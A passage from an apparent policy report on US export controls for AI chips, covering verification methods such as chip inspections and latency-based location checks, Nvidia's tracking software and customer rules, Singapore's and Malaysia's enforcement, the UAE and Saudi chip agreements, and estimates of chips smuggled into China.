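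A refused sale costs Nvidia little as long as it can sell the same production to another buyer, since that buyer's money funds research equally well. Epoch AI reports that Nvidia is lowering the memory specifications of its flagship chip for 2027 because memory is so scarce.

This would change if the boom in data-centre building ended. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese telecoms expert quoted by Global Times, doubts that companies can keep building on this scale unless they earn a return from AI. In a slump, Nvidia would have memory and factory capacity to spare, and could not replace the income from any order that Washington refused.

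## The case for access under conditions

Some researchers would let a foreign data centre get American chips quickly if its owner accepted verifiable conditions, and would cut off its supply if the owner broke them. They consider both refusing chips and selling them freely too crude. Egan, a senior fellow at the Center for a New American Security, wants the largest training clusters to stay in the United States and its closest allies, and partner countries to get computing power below that level. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, has done much of the work on how the checks would operate. Its *Location Verification for AI Chips* argues that tracking chips could reduce the need for bans or licence requirements that cover whole countries.

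Supporters of conditions agree with one camp that American chips in Chinese hands add to Chinese computing power, and with the other that the United States gains when other countries build on American hardware. They add the claim that officials can tell honest data centre operators from dishonest ones cheaply enough to treat the two differently.

Conditional access can work without perfect checks. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) assesses ten methods that could be ready within about a year, and counts a method as useful if it makes cheating more expensive. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) does not discuss conditional access, but similarly argues that export controls in general impose costs on China without being absolute barriers.

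### What each condition prevents

The conditions deal with different kinds of cheating, and each has a gap that another has to fill:

| Condition | What it should prevent | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A trusted operator runs the site | Sales to firms that plan to resell the chips | Honest operators with dishonest customers |
| Sellers and operators check customers | Covered companies buying or renting through intermediaries | Changes of owner after the check |
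| Inspectors count the chips | Chips leaving the building | What the chips are doing |
| Chips report their location | Chips running in a forbidden country | Chips in transit or storage, and who uses them |
| The operator protects model weights | Theft of an American model | Use of the chips for other models |
| Supply comes in stages | A large loss from a single breach | Chips already delivered |

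There is no agreed standard for a trusted operator, now that BIS has abolished the data-centre version of validated end user status. In *Forget tariffs. New US chip rules are the bigger concern*, Chen quotes Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, as wanting Singapore to "shape the standard for trusted AI data centres".

Customer checks often consist only of collecting documents from the customer. For high-risk sales, Avellar and Grunewald would have exporters identify the buyer's parent companies, directors and ultimate owners, and screen them all against US lists with specialised software. Independent auditors would then confirm that exporters had done so. BIS does not yet have a system for accrediting such auditors.

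A single failed customer check can let through a large amount of computing power. RAND reports that TSMC made about three million chip dies for Huawei through a Chinese proxy company, and accuses TSMC of lacking basic due diligence. Together the dies provide as much computing power as about a million H100s, which is more than Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026. TSMC was checking a customer that wanted a chip design manufactured, not a buyer of finished chips, but a data centre faces much the same problem when a new tenant's paperwork looks fine.

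### Counting chips

An inspector can visit a data centre and compare the serial numbers on a sample of chips with the export records. Avellar and Grunewald consider this effective but too expensive for routine use. Such inspections can also fail. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China, and alleged that inspectors had checked non-working replicas. Inspectors therefore need to confirm that the equipment runs. Inspections by video cost less, but the site's staff could stage them or use AI to fake the footage.

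Avellar and Grunewald also propose asking for chips back. BIS would pick serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby US embassy or consulate, which would examine and return them. An owner who had sent a chip to China would struggle to produce it in time. If a tenth of a data centre's chips were missing and BIS asked for 30, the chance of picking at least one missing chip would be

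1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 96 per cent.

If only one chip in a hundred were missing, the chance would fall to 26 per cent, so the method is good at finding large diversions but poor at finding small ones.

Avellar and Grunewald expect the disruption to be minor because data centres replace faulty chips anyway. They cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips in which the operator replaced about 0.45 per cent a year. At that rate, a data centre with 100,000 chips replaces 450 a year, so 30 more would add little work. One with 5,000 chips replaces about 22, so 30 requests would more than double the work. BIS could lend replacement chips, but the burden would still be heavier for small operators.

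Random requests require a registry of who owns each chip. A registry would also help with ordinary inspections, because officials could start from the chips sold instead of the buildings that owners have declared. In Iraq, international nuclear inspectors concentrated on declared facilities and failed to detect a secret weapons programme. But the registry would need to record resales between foreign companies, and Avellar and Grunewald doubt that every government would cooperate.

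### Protecting models and staging supply

An American company that serves its model from a data centre in Brazil must trust the people who run it not to copy the model's weights. Counting chips does not detect this theft, because copying the weights leaves the chips in place. Egan's plan would reduce the risk by keeping the training of the most advanced models in the United States and allied countries, but would not remove it, because companies also want to run their best models near their customers. In November, BIS abolished its controls on exporting weights, so their protection now depends mostly on the developer and its contract with the data centre.

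Staged supply limits the damage if the other checks fail. An operator that wants 20,000 chips might receive 4,000 at a time and get the next batch only after passing an inspection. The AI Diffusion Rule contained a version of this, in which the limits for nationally validated operators rose every quarter.

The threat to stop supply has to outweigh the profit from cheating, which is large. TechRadar's *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* reports that a rack of B300s costs about $600,000 on the international market and that one sold for about $2.8 million in China in October 2026. A shell company has almost nothing to lose by cheating, unlike a company with a building, paying tenants and plans to expand. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes shell companies disappearing after they have shipped the chips. Staged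 supply therefore works best with operators that have already been vetted.

### Locating a chip by the speed of its reply

Satellite navigation is a poor way to track chips. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) points out that the signals often can't get through a data centre's walls and are easy to fake. Most proposals would instead time a chip's reply to a server at a known location, called a landmark. BIS suggested this method to validated operators in January 2025. The chip signs its reply with a secret key so that the landmark can identify it.

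The calculation uses the speed of light, about 300 km per millisecond. Suppose a landmark in Singapore sends a message and receives the reply 2 milliseconds later. The signal had to go out and come back, so it spent an average of at most 1 millisecond on each leg, and the chip is no further away than

(2 ÷ 2) × 300 = 300 km.

Light is slower in optical fibre, at about 200 km per millisecond, so the chip is probably within 200 km. But an owner might have a faster connection than ordinary fibre, and only the 300 km figure is a physical limit.

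A single landmark narrows the chip's location to a circle. Several landmarks narrow it to the area where their circles overlap, as *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) explains. IAPS puts the precision of such methods at between 10 and 1,000 km, which is too imprecise to locate a building but often enough to identify a country.

A slow reply is very weak evidence of smuggling, because internet traffic seldom takes the shortest route and may wait at busy points along the way. In an example from IAPS, a message from Moscow to New York might travel 11,050 km to cover a distance of 7,500 km. IAPS experimented with real network delays and concluded that chips close to a landmark would often miss a limit based on the speed of light, perhaps more than half the time. Officials should treat a slow reply as a reason to check in some other way.

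How much the delays matter depends on geography. The Chinese island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore, so no chip there could reply to a landmark in Singapore in less than about 13 milliseconds. If officials only want to know that a chip in Johor has not gone to China, they can accept any reply faster than that, which leaves plenty of time for ordinary delays. But Hanoi is less than 150 km from the Chinese border. To rule out China, a landmark there would have to receive a reply in under a millisecond, and many chips that had not been moved would fail.

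The method also works only when the chip is switched on and connected, so it cannot track a server being shipped through a port or stored in a warehouse. Avellar and Grunewald would use it as a continuous first check, followed by video inspections or visits when something looked wrong.

They give it their highest rating for effectiveness, meaning that even well-resourced groups linked to a state would find it difficult to evade. They based this rating on judgement, not tests. IAPS's earlier report is more cautious and concludes that current methods would not reliably locate chips held by a skilled and determined adversary in every case. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, add that the secret keys may not be fully secure if an adversary has the chip. They propose recognising each chip by its physical quirks instead, and in small tests they re-identified chips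 with up to 100 per cent accuracy. For now, it seems reasonable to expect location checks to deter commercial smugglers much better than they would deter a government.

### Nvidia's tracking software

Nvidia introduced its own tracking software, now called Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025. Data-centre operators install a program that reports their chips' location, temperature, power use and faults. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, thought the software would do little against smuggling because operators could decline to use it.

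Nvidia has since made it harder to decline. In early November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reported that cloud companies there had to enrol to become official Nvidia partners, who get preferred access to chips. On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require the software for all "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. The software will let them prove the identity and location of their chips when BIS audits them.

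By then the software covered more than 100,000 chips, under 2 per cent of the 5.9 million AI chips that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2026 alone. Coverage will grow with the new requirement, but TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia has not disclosed any penalties for operators that fail to comply.

According to Nvidia's technical description, the software can cryptographically verify a chip's identity only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. Older H100s and H200s can use the service, but without that check. Nvidia also does not automatically receive location data from every customer, as Tom's Hardware reports, so officials may learn where a chip is only when they ask.

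### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require location checks by law. Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and members of both parties sponsored a version in the House. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026. According to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, the Commerce Department would have to require location verification for advanced AI chips sent abroad and study further safeguards, and chipmakers would have to report credible information about diversion.

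The Senate put the act into its version of the annual defence bill. In November, Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, promised to work to keep the Senate's chip measures in the final text, though the Trump administration had not endorsed them (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026). On 3 December the act and the AI Overwatch Act cleared the last obstacle to inclusion in the final defence bill. The act is not yet law, but Eastland notes that Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

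Eastland describes the current requirement as a mechanism for either location tracking or inventory monitoring. A chip that responds to a landmark server within 2 milliseconds provides evidence of its location that does not depend on its owner's honesty, whereas an inventory may be little more than a list the owner keeps. If the final text allows either, the strength of the evidence will depend largely on what the Commerce Department accepts.

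### Conditions on renting

A location check can't protect against the wrong tenant, because a server in Johor will correctly report its location whether a Malaysian hospital or a Chinese AI developer is renting it. Unlike a chip exporter, the data centre operator can still cut off access, but a tenant that has already trained a model and downloaded the weights keeps them.

Somebody therefore has to check what the tenant does while the rental lasts. Avellar and Grunewald suggest comparing the tenant's declared purpose with its line of business, so that unusually heavy use by a small biology laboratory, for example, would raise questions. They rate this as weak, because a front company can choose a business that fits. They have more confidence in audits of how much computing each tenant receives, which an auditor can calculate from the operator's logs and bills:

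operations = number of chips × peak speed × share of peak speed achieved × seconds of use.

A tenant running 700 H100s at 40 per cent of peak speed performs about 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations in a year. An audit would record that total, whereas the Remote Access Rule's threshold does not depend on how long a rental lasts.

Because a tenant could divide its work among several operators, Avellar and Grunewald think cloud companies would need to share information about customers, as banks do to detect fraud. They also concede that some of the most dangerous uses, such as weapons development, may not need an exceptional amount of compute, in which case an audit of heavy users would miss them.

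### Nvidia's 51 per cent rule

Nvidia has reportedly set its own condition on rentals, telling cloud companies to sell at least 51 per cent of their services to non-Chinese customers, according to the Financial Times on 3 November 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tells data center operators to limit business from Chinese customers* says that operators must now track the Chinese share of their business, and that the policy does not seem to exist in any official document. Nvidia's sales staff pass it on by word of mouth. It applies worldwide, but only to new contracts. Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied the report when AFP asked, according to Yeni Şafak's *Nvidia orders partners to cut China exposure*.

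Nvidia's limit is much looser than the Remote Access Rule. An operator with 100,000 H100s could rent 49,000 of them to Chinese companies and stay within the limit, if it charged every customer the same price. Under the rule, its suppliers need a licence once Chinese companies have access to more than 757 of the chips. Nvidia's limit is closer to BIS's older 50 per cent test for covered companies. Nvidia may have wanted to keep its customers below that threshold, though it has not given a reason.

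Even a loose limit can hurt an operator that depends on Chinese tenants. A cloud company in Singapore complained to the Financial Times that it was very hard to find enough other customers outside the United States. Some operators may have to shrink, according to Infobae's *Nvidia exigió que más de la mitad de sus ventas de nube* (2026).

Nvidia had already become more selective about its buyers. In July, after stricter checks in Singapore, Malaysia and Japan, it drew up a list of approved customers. More than half of its previous customers failed the checks, but they could fix the problems and apply again. Infobae reports that Nvidia's staff visit data centres, examine contracts and interview the people who use the chips.

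These terms resemble what advocates of conditional access want, and Nvidia can impose them much faster than BIS can write a rule. But Nvidia loses a sale whenever it turns a customer away, so it has a reason to be lenient when demand is weak. The rule is also unwritten, so operators can't be sure what counts as a Chinese customer, and officials can't easily tell whether Nvidia enforces the limit.

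### Cost, privacy and hidden switches

The chip industry has objected to the cost of tracking. In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association and other trade groups called the Chip Security Act's requirements "burdensome" and asked for a review of whether they were technically feasible. Avellar and Grunewald put the cost of the chip software at under $1 million and that of the landmarks at $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Nvidia's data-centre business takes in $12.5 million about every 15 minutes. The objection is stronger for inspections, audits and customer checks, which need skilled people in many countries. Avellar and Grunewald do not estimate those costs.

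Companies also complained that the original bill gave them only 180 days to comply, when major changes to a chip's design take two or three years. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute, quoted in Transformer, replied that Nvidia's chips already contain the necessary keys. Nvidia has since released tracking software without redesigning its chips, so the objection now applies mainly to older chips.

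Privacy is a more serious worry for foreign governments. Critics compare location checks with the Clipper Chip, a 1990s US proposal that would have given officials access to encrypted communications. Tao Burga of IFP told AI Frontiers that a landmark would reveal only a chip's rough location and nothing about what the customer was doing with it. That is true of a single chip, but IAPS lists detecting large clusters that might be training AI models as a possible use of location data. A foreign government could reasonably object to Washington knowing where its biggest data centres are, even if nobody could read the data inside them.

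Some buyers fear that a chip able to report its location might also let Washington switch it off. Chinese authorities questioned Nvidia about this in 2025, and the company replied that its chips contain no kill switches. Its tracking software can only read data, and Nvidia has published the code so that customers can inspect it. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, claims that the text "explicitly forbids" kill switches. But the clause it quotes only bars reading the bill as *requiring* a mechanism that could hinder a chip, which leaves a company free to add one. IAPS also discusses disabling chips remotely as a possible later step, so buyers have some reason to ask what might follow the location check.

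If these fears drove customers to other suppliers, the conditions would partly defeat their purpose. Huawei can't supply many of those customers in 2026, so most will probably accept tracking for now. But it may affect whom they buy from when they have more choice.

The most damaging objection is that BIS may not have enough staff to act on what the checks find. A location system could flag a hundred suspicious data centres in a week, and someone would then have to visit them. Avellar and Grunewald would leave much of the routine work to exporters and private auditors, and use language models to review documents. They admit that most of their methods still rely on material supplied by the exporter or chip owner. Combining methods helps, because anyone cheating would then have to keep a false inventory consistent with shipping records, customer files and the chips' responses.

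### What the operator gets in return

AI Frontiers suggested in 2025 that location checks could make it easier to sell chips to "swing states", countries on good terms with both Washington and Beijing. The argument for conditional access centres on this exchange, in which the operator accepts more scrutiny and gets its chips sooner.

The US government has so far done more to increase scrutiny of operators than to speed up their access to chips. A Malaysian neocloud that installs Nvidia's software, admits inspectors and turns away Chinese tenants still needs a licence under the Remote Access Rule, which contains no general exemption for operators whose chips report their location. In 2025 Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment doubted that location checks had much of a future, because the government seemed to be losing interest in restricting China's access to chips. The more likely problem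 now seems to be that Congress will make tracking compulsory and leave the licence requirements as they are. Honest operators would then pay for the checks, wait just as long for their chips, and have little reason to volunteer for anything further.

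## What importing countries want, and the Gulf agreements

US officials cannot search a warehouse in Johor or arrest a smuggler in Singapore, so they need help from local governments. In return, those governments want a dependable supply of chips, on terms no worse than their competitors get, and as much control as possible over the data centres in their territory. Singapore and Malaysia have offered help and are still discussing access. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has got much further through an agreement with the Trump administration, which makes it the main test so far of granting access to chips country by country.

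### Predictable supply and equal treatment

Before building a data centre, investors need to know whether they can get chips for it. Malaysia has approved 117 data-centre projects. Its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said on 18 November that the new American rules would give investors "clear direction", according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*. That week he also asked Washington to explain what the licences would involve. Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, called Jeffrey Kessler of BIS the day after the announcement. They discussed the need for consistent rules and agreed to work on practical arrangements for "trusted access", according to CNA's *Singapore, US agree to follow up on arrangements*.

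Equal treatment is harder to get because the Remote Access Rule exempts American cloud companies in Singapore from the country-wide licence requirement that their local competitors face. Garekar (2026), in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*, calls this a two-tier environment.

Nvidia attributed 22 per cent of its revenue to Singapore, but only about 1 per cent of the chips are in use there, according to The Straits Times' *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*. This gap has made Singapore look like an especially serious diversion risk, though part of it has an innocent explanation. Global companies often have bills sent to a regional office and goods delivered elsewhere, as a Singaporean minister told parliament in February 2025 (CNA's *Singapore does not condone businesses who use local ties*). But a buyer can also use this practice to hide where the chips are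 going.

Singapore's Prime Minister Lawrence Wong has offered to let American officials check how companies use chips in the country. The offer covers the chips his government already tracks, but Wong acknowledged in The Straits Times' *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues* that the government does not have full information on where the rest end up.

### Chinese customers

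Garekar names Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent among the Chinese companies that Southeast Asian data centres could serve before November. Ministers have so far avoided a public dispute over these customers. Malaysia's second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, promised to comply with whatever rules apply. He also played down the effect, saying that the operators of Malaysia's largest data centres are mainly Western companies that use most of the capacity themselves (The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*).

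Both countries nevertheless want to keep working with China on AI. According to CNA's *Singapore prepared to facilitate US checks on how advanced chips are deployed*, Wong said in November that ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, had agreed to a Chinese proposal to make 2027 a year of AI cooperation, perhaps on self-driving vehicles and advanced manufacturing. Many such projects would need few advanced chips. But if a Chinese carmaker rented 800 H100s in Singapore to train its driving software, the data centre would need an American licence, even if Singapore's government supported the project.

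Malaysian officials did not at first see a Chinese tenant as a legal problem. On 12 November a reporter asked Johari about a local company accused of channelling chips to Chinese users. He replied that he saw no law under which to investigate the company if it had bought the chips for its own data centres, according to *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). His government has since started checking the company's dealings.

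### Singapore's prosecutions

"We do not enforce America's export controls," Wong said on 24 November, adding that Singapore did not want companies to use the country to get around them. Singapore has no legal duty to enforce another country's unilateral controls, so its prosecutors use fraud law and charge people with lying to the companies that sold them servers.

The main case concerns the Aperia Group, Singaporean companies that bought servers from Dell, Super Micro and Asus. The Straits Times' *Nvidia chips case* reports that prosecutors allege three Aperia managers told these suppliers between November 2023 and February 2025 that an Aperia company would be the end user. The police began investigating after an anonymous tip and found that servers had gone on to Malaysia. They have since frozen about S$1 million and barred the sale of a bungalow worth S$55 million. On 12 November 2026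 they charged a fifth person, a director of one of two companies that had bought 917 servers from Aperia for more than US$100 million. Fakti.bg's *Fifth Defendant in Nvidia Chip Case in Singapore* notes that the authorities say only that the equipment may have contained Nvidia chips.

Fraud law is useful against server smuggling because it applies whatever Singapore thinks of American policy. A careful supplier will not knowingly sell servers for diversion, so a smuggler usually has to lie to get them, and that lie is a crime in Singapore. Fraud law works less well when the supplier asks no questions. Prosecution is also slow. The first charges came in February 2025, and the newest defendant is due back in court in January 2027.

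Singapore complains that it has had too little help with its investigations. CNA's *Singapore seeks to ensure 'trusted access' to AI infrastructure under US restrictions* reports Teo as saying that Super Micro, an American company, had provided very little information about servers in a separate investigation, and that Singapore had told US officials about the difficulty. Wong said that "not all" of the information Singapore requested from the United States had arrived. These accounts come from Singapore alone, and Teo acknowledged that law-enforcement agencies often have reasons for withholding information. Chen, a researcher in Singapore, thinks the government should propose its own reforms instead of waiting for American requests.

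### Malaysia's permits and its missing list

Since July 2025, Malaysia has required permits for the export, transit and transshipment of high-performance AI chips of American origin (The Jakarta Post, *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says*, 2026). Officials learn little from these permits about chips that arrive and stay in Malaysia, and nothing about smugglers who do not apply.

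Johari told parliament on 1 December, "We do not even know who is importing these chips." He has asked the United States for a list of the importers, so that customs officers can watch for equipment being re-exported (The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*). BIS should soon have most of this information from licence applications and exporters' monthly reports. Sharing those records would cost the United States much less than sending its own inspectors.

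Malaysia also plans to make data centres disclose the number of AI chips they import, their electricity use, their locations, and the names of operators and large customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption*. The duty would apply only to chips under US export controls. Johari announced the plan in November, but the government does not expect to put a data-centre bill before parliament until 2027. That is probably too late for the 17 February deadline for operators with many Chinese tenants to get an American licence.

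Until then the ministry depends on operators that have often promised their customers confidentiality. Royce Tan, an analyst quoted by The Jakarta Post, adds that many operators provide only the building and power, and may not know who ultimately uses the computers. This is awkward under the Remote Access Rule, because BIS presumes the worst if a data centre cannot answer questions about its customers.

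Electricity figures will help only a little. The H100 is rated at 700 watts and the B200 at 1,000 watts, so a building whose AI chips draw 10 megawatts could contain about 14,300 H100s, providing 226 million TPP, or 10,000 B200s, providing 360 million. Chips seldom run at exactly their rated power, and cooling, memory and networking equipment also use electricity. A meter could show that a supposedly full data centre is nearly empty, but not that a few hundred chips had gone missing.

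Malaysia has responded most quickly to the Entity List. After BIS added Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, and six related firms in November, Malaysia pledged to tell its data centres not to host them, lease them space or provide them with services. The pledge is broader than the American restriction, which mainly covers supplying the firms with controlled goods. But it applies only to firms that BIS has already named, so a new company with the same owners could rent the space instead.

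Thailand and Indonesia have made similar gestures. Ang (2026), in *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*, reports that Thailand's vice-minister for commerce promised closer scrutiny of data centres, and that Indonesian officials raided a company's office as part of an inquiry the FBI had requested. The officials found server racks with the AI chips missing.

### The Gulf agreements

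On a trip to the Gulf in May 2025, President Trump announced agreements to build large AI data centres in the UAE and Saudi Arabia. The US government abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule the same month. The Cipher Brief reported that the plans included the largest AI campus outside the United States, in the UAE. Critics in both American parties worried that China would get access to the chips through the Gulf and that American companies would build there instead of at home.

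The UAE responded to the second worry by committing to make matching investments in AI infrastructure in the United States, according to Mondaq's *BIS Eases Export Controls On The UAE* (2026). Core42, one of the UAE's two main AI computing companies, is expanding a site in New York State from 18 to 60 megawatts. To address the worry about Chinese access, the UAE promised to prevent the diversion and misuse of American technology.

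The chips did not follow immediately. In November 2025, six months after the announcements, the US government approved sales to G42, the UAE's other main AI computing company, and to Humain, which belongs to Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund. Each could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s, a figure that EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war* (2026) confirms. If each GB300 counts as one B300, the allowance for each company came to

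35,000 × 54,000 = 1.89 billion TPP,

or about 119,000 H100s. That is about a fifth more than the AI Diffusion Rule would have let a single vetted operator hold in one country at the end of 2025, and the operator's limit would have more than doubled during 2026. The administration had dismissed that rule as too restrictive, but its own first approvals for the Gulf were on much the same scale.

These approvals set upper limits on the number of chips. There seems to be no public count of the chips each company has received, so nobody outside the companies and the two governments can easily tell whether the limits have held back construction.

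### The UAE's special status

On 10 July 2026 BIS gave the UAE a standing exception in *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026). BIS moved the country into a group of close allies for export purposes but kept the licence requirement for AI chips, except where the recipient and all end users are on an approved list. The list includes UAE government agencies, G42, Core42 and eight American companies: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. BIS also said it would look favourably on licence applications involving MGX, Abu Dhabi's AI investment fund.

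Other companies can ask to join the list. The commerce secretary must decide within 30 days, after consulting the secretary of state and the national security adviser. BIS considers an applicant's record and ability to comply. However, The National Law Review's *BIS Eases US Export Controls for UAE* (2026) calls the process undefined and predicts that some private companies will gain little from the change in the near term.

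G42 and Core42 have their status for only 270 days. It expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS decides otherwise, and to keep it they must become "U.S. companies" or apply like anyone else. BIS has not explained what becoming a US company involves, but it could mean moving the headquarters, accepting an American parent or changing the shareholders. June Park, a political economist interviewed by EnterpriseAM, expects Abu Dhabi to try to keep the status without restructuring the companies. The eight American companies have no such expiry date, so even in the Gulf country with the best access, a local company has less certainty than its American competitors.

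The Remote Access Rule, which Holland & Knight list as adding a new licence requirement for AI chips going to the UAE, with an exception for approved entities, essentially kept the July arrangement. BIS had to write the requirement into the regulations in November because it was abolishing the worldwide licence requirement from the AI Diffusion Rule. Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* (2026) explains that in July BIS had relied on that worldwide requirement for the most powerful chips, and had stated only in the July rule's preamble that it would keep enforcing it in the UAE.

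Approval also does not override controls based on what a data centre does with its chips. G42 can import B300s without a licence, but its supplier would still need one if G42 rented more than 12 million TPP to a Chinese company.

The result is a different set of privileges in each place:

| Who wants the chips | Singapore or Malaysia | UAE | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large American cloud company | No licence, but monthly reports | No licence if on the approved list | Licence |
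| Leading local AI company | Licence | No licence for G42 and Core42 until April 2027 | Licence, which Humain has |
| Other local company | Licence | Licence, or a place on the approved list | Licence |

A Singaporean company would probably welcome the UAE's arrangement, since it could at least apply once for a status instead of needing licences for its purchases. Singapore's talks on trusted access might eventually produce a similar arrangement.

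### Why the UAE got more than Saudi Arabia

Saudi Arabia was in the same position as the UAE in November 2025, but it still depends on a licence, which Park warns "may be ephemeral". The July rule does not mention Saudi Arabia. Park gives two main reasons for the difference. The UAE has been a Major Defense Partner of the United States since 2024, a status that only India shares, and BIS keeps an export control officer there who works with the local authorities. It is not clear whether Saudi Arabia has a comparable arrangement. The UAE also signed its AI agreement six months earlier, which may also have contributed.

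Links with China explain the difference less well. G42 has cut its ties with Huawei, while Huawei has run a cloud service in Saudi Arabia since 2023. But some of Abu Dhabi's state funds still invest in China.

BIS's published reasons for the July rule were largely political. It cited more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States and the UAE's role in Operation Epic Fury, the American and Israeli strikes on Iran that began in February 2026. It also praised the UAE's own export controls. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) connects the decision with the UAE's growing importance to American strategy on Iran. The published text does not limit how many chips an approved company can receive or require anyone to count them or verify their location, though the agreement between the two governments may contain such terms.

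Another possible influence on the chip approvals is a $500 million deal in which an Abu Dhabi company bought 49 per cent of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency business. Democratic members of Congress have asked whether the deal affected the approvals. EnterpriseAM reports no evidence that it did, but the suspicion is harder to dismiss when officials choose individual companies than when they apply a published standard to everyone.

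The Gulf case therefore shows that the United States will grant chips in bulk to a country it values. It is weaker evidence that buyers can gain access by accepting conditions, because a Malaysian company that accepts every check still can't offer the United States help in a war with Iran.

### Control over infrastructure

Gulf governments are paying for data centres partly because they want to depend less on other countries for AI. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute told EnterpriseAM that sovereignty is a matter of degree and that the Gulf is gaining more of it by using cheap energy, its own capital and open AI models. He thinks joining America's computing network will give the Gulf more autonomy over time, because American companies will come to need the Gulf too.

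For now, importing countries depend on the United States far more than it depends on them. Nearly all the chips come from Nvidia, AMD's and Qualcomm's need the same American approvals, and much of the software comes from OpenAI, Microsoft and Oracle. A government that had built a data centre for 100,000 chips but received only half of them would find it hard to resist a new American condition.

American planners have the opposite worry. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) warns that host governments could gain leverage over the United States if much of its AI computing moved abroad, since a data centre is expensive to replace. Soliman expects much the same shift but welcomes it. Google's charitable arm helped pay for the Brookings project, and Google is one of the eight American companies with licence-free access in the UAE.

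### Data centres as targets

On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services sites, two in the UAE and one in Bahrain, in response to Operation Epic Fury. According to Brookings, the strikes damaged the buildings and cut their power, and water from the fire-suppression systems did further harm. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had attacked the Bahrain site because it helped supply intelligence to the US military. In September, Amazon said it could not restore access to data that customers had kept in only one of its UAE zones.

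Export licences don't protect data centres from physical attack. A company can keep every chip in the approved building and turn away every Chinese tenant, and still lose the building to an attack. Brookings points out that an agreement with the host government can't guarantee a data centre's physical safety either, because the attacker is not a party to it. BIS counted the UAE's part in the war as a reason to send it more chips, but the war also showed how vulnerable those chips would be to attack.

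At Epoch AI's estimate of $40,000 for a B300, the 35,000 chips that G42 could buy in 2025 would cost $1.4 billion, and they could all be in one place. Fences, gatehouses and vehicle barriers for a site cost only $5 million to $20 million, but they do not stop drones. Reinforced buildings, underground halls and air defences would help more, though Brookings doubts that they would reliably withstand a long campaign by cheap drones, which could also attack the power supply. Construction has continued so far, with 2.2 gigawatts of data-centre capacity being built in the Middle East in addition to the existing 1 gigawatt or so.

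How much an attack matters depends on what the data centre was doing. A large cloud company can serve a chatbot's users from another country, and they may notice only slower replies. A cluster that was training a new model is much harder to replace, because few other sites have enough chips. Jesse Marks, a consultant quoted by EnterpriseAM, notes that a state running its own tax or banking systems may also have nowhere else to put them. One remedy is a "digital embassy", where a state keeps its servers abroad under its own law. Estonia has stored copies of government databases in Luxembourg this way since 2019. No Gulf state has one yet, and Marks thinks few countries will readily host computers they are not allowed to inspect.

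A data centre abroad is also subject to local law in peacetime. Brookings notes that even close allies may have the power to make a company disclose data or change how it operates. In a serious dispute, a host government could take control of the site. BIS could then refuse to license more chips for that country, but it could not recover the chips already there or any model weights stored with them.

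## How many chips are diverted to China

By the end of 2025, smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents of computing power into China, according to the median estimate in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). The 90 per cent confidence interval runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate covers chips that physically entered China in breach of US export controls, not chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

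The median is about 3 per cent of the world's AI computing power, but about a third of China's. It is also three times the computing power of all the H20s that China imported legally before April 2025, when BIS began to require licences for them. The H20 is a weaker chip that Nvidia designed to comply with earlier US rules.

Public allegations of diversion add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, which Epoch AI equates to roughly a quarter of what China had imported legally or made itself. That legal supply must therefore be about 1.2 million, and the smuggled share of the total is

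660,000 ÷ (660,000 + 1,200,000) ≈ 35 per cent.

Smuggled chips would make up 19 per cent of Chinese computing power at the low end of the interval and 57 per cent at the high end. The share also depends on what counts as Chinese computing power. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives a total of about 2.7 million H100-equivalents, including rented foreign capacity, and smuggled chips would make up about a quarter of that.

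### Chips missing from legal channels

Every smuggled chip has to leave the legal supply chain and then reach a user in China, and Epoch AI estimates the total once from each end. For the first estimate, its researchers listed the diversions that prosecutors and journalists had alleged for 2024 and 2025, leaving out attempts known to have failed. Two cases make up almost nine-tenths of the computing power:

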